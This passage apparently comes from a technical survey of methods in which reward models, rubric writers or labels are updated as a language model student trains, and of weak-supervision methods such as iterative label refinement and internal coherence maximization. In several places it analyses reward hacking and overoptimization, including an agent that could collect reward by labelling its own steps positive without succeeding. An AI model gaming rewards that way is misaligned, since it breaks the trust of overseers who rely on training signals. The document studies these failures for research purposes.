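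## Judges retrained as the student changes

Researchers also retrain judges on their students' latest answers, to counter judge drift and overoptimization.

The methods repeat the same three steps. The student trains on the judge's scores, the researchers build new comparisons from the updated student's answers, and the judge trains on those comparisons. Labelling the new comparisons is the difficult part. Labels from people or a program give the judge information about answers it has not seen before, but labels from the judge itself, or from the student it has just trained, may only reinforce the judge's existing preferences.

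Some methods described as co-evolution do not retrain the judge. In *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student with seven billion parameters competes against the stored answers of three other models, and its results determine which opponent it meets next. The judge and the opponents never change. After 500 steps, the student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.0 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best student trained against only one of these opponents.

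### What developers have documented

Large developers have updated their judges with new human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected answers from their current best model, had people compare them, and trained a new reward model on those comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 team also gathered new human comparisons as its model changed.

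During reinforcement learning for its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot AI kept training its judge on the student's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions, according to the company's 2025 report. The labels came from checking those answers. The company used the same judge to compare answers to open-ended prompts, which assumes that skill at judging mathematics or code carries over to judging prose.

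### Mutual-Taught

Shi and colleagues wanted to update the judge without people or answer keys. Their student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their judge was an open reward model of the same size. They divided the 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback into three parts, for a first student update, a judge update and a second student update. The method has five steps:

1. The student writes five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The chosen answer is the shortest of those with above-average scores, and the rejected answer is the one with the lowest score.
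2. The student trains on these pairs with DPO. The researchers save a copy every 50 steps and keep the one that wins most often against the previous student on 2,000 fixed prompts, with the reward model as the judge. If no copy wins at least 60 per cent of the time, the loop stops.
3. The old and new versions of the student answer another set of prompts. The newer answer counts as the better one.
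4. The researchers discard a pair if the reward model scores the newer answer far below the older one. The cut-off is one standard deviation of its scores for the older answers.
5. The original reward model trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs that it labelled itself during the first student update.

The second student update then uses the retrained reward model. These are the win rates, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the grader:

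| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Meta-rewarding, three rounds | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 33.6 | 30.3 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, first student update | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught, second student update | 54.1 | 38.4 |

Iterative DPO is the most useful comparison for Mutual-Taught, because its student also generates new answers each round but its reward model stays fixed. Mutual-Taught finished 6.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.7 points ahead on Arena-Hard. But it was already 4.8 and 3.6 points ahead after the first student update, before its reward model had changed, so something other than the reward model update must explain that early lead, such as the lower learning rate in the iterative DPO runs or Mutual-Taught's selection of the best checkpoint.

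Two other experiments give better evidence that the new judge helped. In one, the reward model trained only on pairs it had labelled itself, and the student scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on Arena-Hard, about level with iterative DPO. The benefit therefore seems to have come almost entirely from the comparisons between old and new answers rather than from extra training on the judge's own labels.

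In the other experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a different student, Mistral 7B, with a single round of DPO, once for each version of the reward model. Mistral's win rate was 42.0 per cent with the original reward model, 45.5 with the first retrained version and 46.8 with the second. The runs differed only in the reward model. The gain also shows that the reward model had learned more than how to score one student.

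On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all the increase came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4 to 95.7 per cent. Scores for ordinary chat fell slightly, and safety scores ended where they started.

### Whether newer answers are better

The label in step 3 is a guess based on averages. Suppose the quality of a student's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an update raises the average by $d$. The chance that a randomly drawn new answer is better than an old one is

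$$P(\text{newer is better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is 0.5, 64 per cent of the labels are right. If the student has nearly stopped improving and $d$ is 0.1, 53 per cent are right. If the update made the student worse and $d$ is −0.2, only 44 per cent are right, and the judge learns to prefer the worse answers.

Even when most labels are right, they do not show which changes improved the answers. Suppose the original judge slightly favours a confident tone. The student becomes both more accurate and more confident, and every new answer is labelled as better. The retrained judge can learn to reward both changes, and the next student may become more confident still. The judge's scores then rise as the two models drift together, so training appears to be succeeding.

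Shi and colleagues' results contain two tests of the assumption. In the first, they divided 40,000 prompts into four parts and updated the student four times:

| Student update | New student's wins according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3 |

The fourth update lowered the AlpacaEval score by 4.6 points, but the reward model still preferred the new student's answers more than half the time. The 60 per cent rule correctly rejected this update. A 55 per cent threshold would have accepted it, and the next set of comparisons would have rewarded the decline. The paper tests the rule on only this failure, so the right threshold for another student or judge is uncertain.

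On the second test, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the student's accuracy fell from 75.2 per cent before training to 70.7 per cent after Mutual-Taught. Iterative DPO, which does not update the judge, lowered it slightly more, to 69.7 per cent. Updating the judge therefore did not cause the decline, but it did not prevent it either.

The filter in step 4 removes a newer answer only when the old reward model scores the older one much higher. It can't catch a decline that the reward model scores as progress. A stricter filter would keep only the pairs in which the old reward model scored the newer answer higher, but this would remove the labels that could correct that model. When Shi and colleagues tried the stricter filter, the reward model did slightly better on RewardBench but the student did worse on AlpacaEval.

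They also offer a proof that every cycle improves the result, but it assumes that the labels are right on average, which is the point in doubt. The proof also measures progress by the average reward, which a reward model can raise by adding the same amount to every score, without changing any preference.

### Rubrics that change with the student

A judge's standards can also change while the model that applies them stays fixed. In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), one Qwen3-8B model learns both to answer prompts and to write a rubric for each prompt. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B model scores the answers using the rubric. Training alternates between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics.

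A rubric earns a high reward if it leads the small judge to score the better of two answers well above the worse one:

$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^{+}) - J(q,r,a^{-})\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for an answer to question $q$ under rubric $r$. The supposedly better answer is $a^{+}$ and the supposedly worse one is $a^{-}$. $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted rubric under which these answers score 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51.

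The preference labels require no human judgment and again come mainly from time order, with the student's current answer counted as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. In a second method, the model reads an answer, guesses the question behind it and answers the guessed question, and this new answer counts as worse. In a third, an answer written with the rubric in the prompt counts as better than one written without it. The paper describes the default as a mix of all three, but in its table of variants, time order alone has the best result and the mixture scores lower.

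These are the students' average scores on twelve benchmarks, in per cent:

| Source of the student's rewards | Average |
|---|---|
| Skywork, a leading open reward model | 59.7 |
| Rubrics by GPT-4.1 | 66.7 |
| Rubrics by Qwen3-8B without rubric training | 67.5 |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 68.0 and 68.3 |
| Rubric writer and student trained in alternation | 69.3 |

Training the rubric writer in alternation with the student gave an average score 1.0 point higher than the better of the two runs with a frozen writer. The alternating version scored lower on six of the twelve benchmarks, and its overall advantage came from large leads on a programming test and AlpacaEval. Changing the length of the alternating phases moved the average by as much as 1.4 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence that continual updating helps.

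Skywork scored 86.4 per cent on RewardBench 2 and EvoLM's rubrics with their small judge scored 46.0 per cent, yet Skywork produced a much weaker student. Li, Xin and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization.

Training made the rubrics more specific. The share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9 to 0.3 per cent. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained rubric based 80 per cent of the score on whether the answer was 144. A small model can check that easily. But the rubric writer has no answer key, and it shares all its weights with the student. If it miscalculates, the student may well make the same mistake, and the judge will reward the wrong answer.

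Some outside evidence suggests that EvoLM's rubrics did not drift away from human standards. On health questions, they ranked pairs of answers in the same order as expert-written rubrics 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.0 for the untrained rubric writer and 52.5 for GPT-4.1. On research questions, the figures were 59.3, 57.2 and 51.0. Guessing would be right about half the time.

### Retraining only when scores stop being useful

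Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, argue that a fixed schedule updates the rubrics at the wrong times. Their method, called RACE, uses the same two Qwen models as EvoLM. Both methods train with GRPO, which has the student write several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

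Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all eight answers get the same score, every $A_i$ is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues reran EvoLM's fixed schedule, this happened for 27 to 32 per cent of prompts up to step 800 and for 44 per cent at step 1,000. The student's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

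Nearly equal scores cause a different problem, because the formula gives a small difference that may mean nothing as much weight as a large one. If half the answers score 0.90 and half 0.91, it gives them values of −1 and +1, just as it would for scores of 0 and 1.

RACE therefore sorts the groups of answers. The student trains on a group only if its scores clearly differ. If the scores hardly differ and the answers are much alike, RACE ignores the group. If the answers vary but their scores hardly differ, RACE treats this as a rubric failure and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for rubric training. That training begins once high, nearly equal scores are common and ends when the rubrics stop improving.

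The labels for these saved pairs come from the old rubric. A new rubric earns a reward for separating the two answers in the same order as before:

$$R = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the gaps between the two answers' scores under the old and new rubrics. If the old gap was 0.02, a new gap of 0.04 earns 0.8 and a gap of 0.05 or more earns 1. A rubric that reverses the order gets a negative reward, even if the reversal is correct. If the old scores were exactly equal, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better.

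RACE's rubric training can thus make an existing distinction clearer, but its labels contain no new evidence about which answer is better. The student still averaged 73.0 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and scored higher on each. The EvoLM scores match those in EvoLM's paper to the decimal, so they are probably copied from it. However, the rerun came within 0.6 points of them on the four benchmarks that allow a check. The main comparison leaves out the programming test and AlpacaEval, where EvoLM had its largest leads over a frozen rubric writer.

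Chen, Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

| Version | Student's average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 |
| Sorting and switching thresholds never adjusted | 72.1 |
| Rubric training on randomly chosen groups | 71.4 |
| Fixed 50-step phases | 71.3 |
| Student trains on every group | 70.8 |

The largest drop came from letting the student train on every group. Much of RACE's benefit may therefore come from discarding unhelpful scores, which a developer could do with a fixed judge. None of these variants keeps the same sorting while removing rubric training, so we can't tell how much the changing rubrics added.

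In both methods the final scoring model stays fixed, so the rubric writer learns which wording works on one small judge. EvoLM also tested training with five small judges to make the rubrics more general. OLMo 3 7B, a model outside that group, then applied the new rubrics to JudgeBench, another test of judging. One of the three versions raised its accuracy from 40.2 to 46.2 per cent, but the other two lowered it.

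### One model in both roles

EvoLM and RACE each use one set of weights both to answer and to write rubrics, which saves memory. When Li, Xin and colleagues used separate models, the student's average was the same, 69.3 per cent.

Using one model as both student and judge could help if solving problems and judging solutions rely on the same skills. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. The student answers questions with known solutions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. SPARK then uses the marked answers to train the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and repair a wrong one. Because every judgement label comes from the answer key, each round gives the judge new and reliable information.

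| Training | Mathematics, seven benchmarks | Judging, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on solving | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on judging | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO on both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Training on either skill improved the other. SPARK describes better judging as a source of better rewards, but during training the student's reward for solving problems comes from the answer key, not the judge. Learning to judge can affect its solutions only through the shared weights, so SPARK is not a full example of the loop.

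Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, found that the same idea can do harm. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 311 short Python problems, using an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed frozen. One version used only GRPO, with unit tests supplying the reward. The other also trained the same adapter to choose between two programs and to repair failed ones. HumanEval is a separate programming test:

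| Measure | GRPO, round 5 | With judging and repair, round 5 | With judging and repair, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training solutions that passed | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval solutions that passed | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |

The original model also scored 79.6 per cent on HumanEval. In the version with extra training, success on the training problems rose between rounds 5 and 6, but its HumanEval score stayed below its starting point. By round 5 this version had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as the GRPO version. Its training answers shrank from 185 tokens to 86 by round 6, and its ability to repair programs did not improve.

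Batjargal and Tomuro think that the adapter could not handle such different tasks, since choosing between programs takes one token and writing one takes many. Their evidence does not establish this cause, partly because they did not test separate adapters. They also ran each version with only one random seed, and the difference on HumanEval at round 5 is about four problems out of 164. The second version took more training steps, and when the student had no correct program available, it learned from the dataset's reference solution, which could explain some of the shortening. Still, the large rise in KL divergence shows that a student can drift even when a program checks every answer.

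### Self-assessment as a reward

In *Self-Guide*, the same model acts and assesses its own progress. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, trained agents to complete household tasks, science experiments and online purchases in text simulations. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. The assessment goes into the prompt for the next action and can also supply a reward:

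$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

$R_{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the simulation, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each $g_t$ is 0.1, 0 or −0.1, according to the label. The weight $\lambda$ stays at zero for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, and returns to zero between steps 70 and 80.

The schedule matters because self-praise can be worth more than success. A shopping task allows 15 actions, so an agent that labels every step positive can collect 1.5 points without buying the right item. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rates on shopping were:

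| Use of the assessments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| In the prompt only | 49.2% |
| In the prompt and as a reward from the start | 39.7% |
| As a reward from step 40, never withdrawn | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from putting the assessments in the prompt. Also using them as a reward added another 7.1 points with the full schedule, but lowered performance by 9.5 points when they were used this way from the start of training. The simulation's reward anchors training because it is the only reward at the beginning and end.

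Wang and colleagues also tested whether the assessments improved. They held the acting model at its step-40 version and gave it assessments from different stages of training. Its success rate was 18.0 per cent with assessments from step 10, 25.0 per cent with those from step 40 and 27.0 per cent with those from step 80. The assessments therefore became more useful with continued training, though most of the gain came before they began to earn rewards.

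They then compared this continually updated guidance with guidance learned in advance. For the latter, they used a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, to train a 1.7-billion-parameter assessor on a fixed set of household attempts. Using its assessments as a reward made the agent's training unstable, and putting them only in the prompt gave no lasting gain. Wang and colleagues blame the mismatch between the old attempts and the agent's new behaviour. But each kind of guidance was also learned from a different source, so the result does not show that freezing the assessor was the cause. A more direct test would be to freeze the agent's own assessor at step 40 and continue training the agent.

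### Anchors outside the loop

A judge and student can agree more and more while both get worse, so retraining needs evidence that neither model controls. Human labels on the student's latest answers are the most general kind of evidence, but also the most expensive.

Checkable answers cost less and work well as labels, but they cover only some tasks and don't prevent declines in skills they don't measure. In Batjargal and Tomuro's experiment, the student got worse at other problems even though the test results were correct. They cite a study of self-improving coding agents in which 73.8 per cent of runs on one kind of task raised the reward without a matching gain on held-out tests. A developer therefore needs separate problems for evaluation even when the training rewards are accurate.

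Some recent systems anchor the judge in other ways. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) keeps retraining a critic for agents, but the critic's prompt includes the official task score and an instruction to base its advice strictly on that score. *AMARIS* (2026) changes one set of rubric criteria during training and keeps another fixed. The fixed criteria limit how far the standards can move, but any fault in them remains throughout training.

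A developer can also test a revised judge before using it. In *MetaRubric* (2026), a panel of models assesses held-out answers against the original criteria before seeing the proposed revision. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a scoring system on counterexamples, checks that each repair still works on earlier cases, and then freezes the system while it is in use. The student can't influence the frozen system, but it may still exploit a fault that the tests missed.

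Methods based on time order assume that the student's newer answers are better than its older ones, and a small human check could test this directly. After each update, people could compare 200 pairs of old and new answers without knowing which were which. If 64 per cent of the newer answers were better, the result would usually be well above the 50 per cent expected by chance, since the standard error is about 3.5 points. If only 53 per cent were better, 200 comparisons would not reliably show that the student had improved, and the developer would have little reason to train the judge on those labels.

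## Replacing training demonstrations instead of optimising preferences

A developer who can't get reliable new labels for a judge can leave the judge as it is and use its comparisons to improve the demonstrations that the student copies. The student then influences its own training, because some of its answers become demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) present one version of this method, iterative label refinement (ILR), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*.

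They first tested how well the usual pipeline, SFT followed by DPO, performs when both the demonstrations and the comparisons contain many mistakes. They fine-tuned a small model on correct demonstrations, then used its answers to new prompts as the student's demonstrations. They trained another copy of the small model to compare answers, using pairs that each contained a correct demonstration and a worse answer from a partly trained version of the first copy.

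After SFT, the students were more accurate than their supervisors on every task, as in many of Burns and colleagues' experiments. But they also learned some of the supervisors' mistakes, and they did much worse than students trained on correct demonstrations.

### Why DPO failed

DPO should have closed some of that gap, but it added little or nothing to SFT and sometimes made the student worse. Ye and colleagues traced this to the KL penalty, whose strength depends on $\beta$. They ran four rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different values of $\beta$. Smaller values worked better when an oracle compared the answers by checking them against the known solutions. With the small judge, however, small values led to overoptimization and lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger values helped.

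A penalty weak enough to let the judge correct one of the student's mistakes can also let the judge make the student worse at another problem. Suppose bad demonstrations have taught the student a faulty method, so that it solves one problem correctly only 10 per cent of the time, while the judge prefers the correct answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. Under the formula behind DPO, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original student, the best student solves this problem 87 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 11 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 3. On a second problem, the original student is right half the time and the judge prefers the wrong answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. The student's success rate falls to 2 per cent if $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 47 per cent if $\beta$ is 3.

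DPO improved the same students when the oracle made the comparisons, so bad demonstrations alone did not make it fail. DPO can also work with a weak judge. Tao and Li's tiny judge did about as well as human labellers, but it was judging general helpfulness and harmlessness, where mistakes on close calls matter little. They matter more in mathematics, where one of two similar answers may be wrong.

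### How iterative label refinement works

ILR uses the same kind of comparison to decide which demonstrations to keep. Each round has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained student on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
4. Ask the supervisor to choose between the current demonstration and the new answer.
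5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15 per cent of the dataset. If more than that lost, replace those on which the supervisor was most confident.
6. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it has memorised from its training prompts, but is more likely to improve on its data when given new prompts. The exchange resembles co-training, although the two copies are given different prompts rather than different evidence about the same prompts.

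Starting again from the pretrained model removes the need for a KL penalty. The new student can differ greatly from the last one, and it inherits earlier mistakes only where they remain in the data. After one round, ILR's student had moved further from the first SFT model than DPO's student had. Two SFT runs can produce somewhat different models even from the same data, so this distance alone does not show progress.

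### Results with small models as supervisors

Ye and colleagues compared ILR and DPO in four settings. BIRD tests whether a model can write database queries that return the right result. SaferPaca mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that the model should refuse, and GPT-4o compares the student's answers with reference answers. The last column gives the approximate range of the published graphs, which cover both methods over all rounds:

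| Task | Supervisor | Student | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 35 to 38.5% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 66 to 72% |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | 36 to 44% |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 59 to 67% |

ILR improved the student more than DPO did in all four settings. Its lead was at most about 3.5 points in the first setting and about 8 points in the last two. On GSM8K, ILR helped the larger student more, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the method may suit even more capable models. But the larger student also had a better supervisor, so its larger gain may not be due to its size.

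On GSM8K, the demonstrations became steadily more accurate over the rounds. When the oracle made the comparisons, their accuracy approached or passed that of a student trained on correct demonstrations.

In this comparison, ILR and DPO differ both in how they use the feedback and in which answers the judge compared. For DPO, the judge compared two answers from the same student, which are often similar in quality. For ILR, at least at first, it compared an answer from the small supervisor with one from a larger model. The judge may have been more accurate on ILR's pairs because they are closer to its own training data, in which the worse answer always came from a small model. Running DPO on ILR's pairs would separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of how the feedback is used.

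ILR also acted only on the judge's most confident choices and ignored new answers too similar to the old ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* suggests that using the judge's confidence could help DPO as well. Its method gives each preference pair more weight when the weak judge is more confident. With a fifth of the human labels, it produced a better model than ordinary DPO did with all of them. Preference training may therefore work better with a weak judge than the comparison with ILR implies.

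### The study with people

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people under time pressure. Online workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 instructions, spending one or two minutes on each. In other tasks, workers compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds. Each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. The student model was Llama 3 70B.

ILR improved quickly and finished ahead of DPO. In one case, a worker had explained "random forest" as a wood that does not appear on maps. Another worker chose the student's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method, so it replaced the original. On more than a fifth of the questions, participants were at least moderately confident that the new answer was better.

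The cap in this study was 10 per cent per round, so ILR replaced at most 200 of the 1,000 demonstrations over two rounds. Participants chose fewer of the student's answers in the second round, either because the student was no longer producing clear improvements or because its answers had become harder to assess in under a minute.

DPO also improved, then levelled off. The researchers note that this pattern resembles their simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so people apparently judged these answers well even when rushed. The study therefore supports ILR where demonstrations are the main problem, but hardly tests it where both demonstrations and comparisons are poor. DPO was also at some disadvantage because the researchers collected its comparisons with $\beta$ at 0.1 and reused them for other values, so students trained with those values learned from another student's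 answers in the second round.

### Whether being right more than half the time is enough

According to Ye and colleagues, the demonstrations will become more accurate as long as the supervisor chooses the better answer more than half the time. This holds only under a further condition. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Let $r$ be the share of prompts on which only the new answer is right, $s$ the share on which only the old one is right, and $q$ the supervisor's accuracy on these two groups. On all other prompts, replacement makes no difference to accuracy. With no cap on replacements, the dataset's accuracy changes by

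$$rq - s(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 0.6, $r$ is 0.15 and $s$ is 0.10, the change is 0.09 − 0.04, a gain of 5 percentage points. If $r$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.15, it is 0.03 − 0.06, a loss of 3 points, although the supervisor is just as accurate as before. The dataset improves only if

$$q > \frac{s}{r+s}$$

In the first case, a supervisor that is right 41 per cent of the time is accurate enough, but in the second it has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. The rule that a supervisor must be right more than half the time is exact only when $r$ and $s$ are equal.

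The difference $r - s$ is the accuracy of the new answers minus the accuracy of the old ones. ILR starts with an advantage because students trained on poor demonstrations usually give more accurate answers than the demonstrations do. Each successful round makes the demonstrations more accurate, so the supervisor has to be better in the next round unless the student improves as fast.

Under simplified assumptions, the point where progress stops has a neat form. Suppose that all prompts are equally hard, and that the student gives a fresh answer in each round that is right with probability $p$, regardless of its earlier answers. Repeated replacement then brings the dataset's accuracy $a$ to the level at which

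$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $p$ at 0.45 and $q$ at 0.6, this level is 55 per cent, so the dataset can become more accurate than the student that supplied the answers. A student trained on it may raise the level again. Real students tend to repeat their mistakes, so wrong answers are harder to remove from the data than in this model.

The supervisor is useful only if it raises accuracy more than replacing every demonstration without comparison, which changes accuracy by $r - s$. In the first example, both methods gain 5 points when the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, so the supervisor adds nothing. To improve on blind replacement, it has to be right more than a fraction $r/(r+s)$ of the time.

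Ye and colleagues tried blind replacement, with the same cap in each round, and the student got worse. The models that wrote the new answers had trained on only half the data, so they may have been less accurate than the demonstrations they replaced. The researchers suggest model collapse as another cause. If they are right, the inequality does not account for all of the harm, because a dataset can become more accurate while losing variety.

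The accuracy of the demonstrations does not show whether the remaining mistakes follow a pattern. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the most common of a model's own answers serves as the label. Randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of correct labels left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. A supervisor that always accepts one attractive kind of wrong answer could therefore raise the accuracy of the demonstrations and still produce a worse student model.

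*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different refinement method, in which a strong model reads some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels. In the paper's theory, the examples help the model infer which of several hidden concepts the task involves, but they rarely make it certain. Suppose the model gives the right concept a 90 per cent probability, and its labels are correct 80 per cent of the time under that concept and 30 per cent under another. Its labels will then be 75 per cent correct on average, and collecting more labels in the same way will not raise that to 80 per cent. ILR's comparisons provide information that this theory does not include, so the proof does not apply directly to ILR.

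### Internal coherence maximization

ILR needs a supervisor to choose between answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method meant to find good labels without one. ICM applies to tasks with a few possible labels, such as whether a claim is true or which of two answers is better. It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them.

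For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the search tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts each label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as labelling A as better than B and B as better than A. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

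Suppose the task is to label four claims as true or false. Two claims compare the harmlessness of honesty and lying, one in each direction, and the other two do the same for writing correct code and cheating on its tests. Labels that favour honesty and correct code are consistent, but so are labels that favour lying and cheating. The first set scores higher because the model's existing idea of harmlessness makes those labels more predictable.

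Checking every possible set of labels is impractical, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and then works on one example at a time, sometimes revising earlier labels. At each step, it gives the example the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps the search recover from a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at first and about 2 per cent after 1,000 steps.

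The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources. The model had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks:

| Task | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a GSM8K solution is correct | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Whether an answer in TruthfulQA is true | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which of two Alpaca answers is better | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
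| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM's labels came close to the correct ones on three tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. Each human training label for Alpaca came from one person, whereas the test labels were the majority choice of four, so part of ICM's lead may come from noise in the human labels. Human annotators identified the blog author only 60 per cent of the time, so that task is a small example of a model with an ability its supervisors lack.

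Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers for a reward model based on Claude Sonnet 4, and trained an assistant on its scores. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on human labels. A separate Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These examples were too long to fit in one prompt, as the full ICM search requires, so the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it relabel the part left out, much as ILR does with its two halves.

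### Where coherent labels fail

ICM can find only a concept that the pretrained model already associates with the task. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. This failure is harmless, because nobody would expect a model to know about that preference. It would be more serious if ICM's labels followed some other concept that is more prominent in the model than the truth.

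Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not run ICM, but their closest substitute has a model label examples, then relabel them over several rounds with its previous labels in the prompt. In an earlier comparison, this method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. They also tested several classifiers that read a model's activations.

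Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, the researchers asked for labels of factual accuracy, but nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than factual accuracy. Such labels can be perfectly coherent, and the developer could not detect the problem from the objective.

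The other two challenges concerned the data. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe computer commands, methods that learned from them without labels were poor at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. And when the data mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct label, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

Some of ICM's success also depends on small datasets. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that training on correct labels began to outperform ICM when the dataset grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. They reason that a larger dataset can teach a model something new, whereas ICM can only bring out what the model already knows. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this reasoning with a proof that such methods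 work when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well.

Coherence seems to have some value beyond accuracy. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compares ICM's labels with less coherent ones of the same accuracy, using both as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels did better on all four datasets, by about eight points on two surveys of opinion. This result is compatible with the finding that patterned errors do more harm than random ones, because random errors average out over a large training set but can hide what the task is in a prompt with a few dozen examples. A coherent pattern helps the model only if it is close to the one the developer wants.

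### Replacing labels during training

Several methods from 2026 revise the training data as the student improves, without stopping for a separate search. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, do this for mathematics problems whose answer keys contain errors. They noticed that a student improves early in training even on problems with wrong labels, because what it learns from the other problems carries over.

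Online Label Refinement waits for an initial period, then tracks the student's most common answer to each problem. It replaces the label with that answer if the answer's share of the student's attempts has been rising and the answer has been the most common one more often than any other so far. If the label is 40 but the student answers 42 in three of its eight attempts, then four, then six, the new label is 42.

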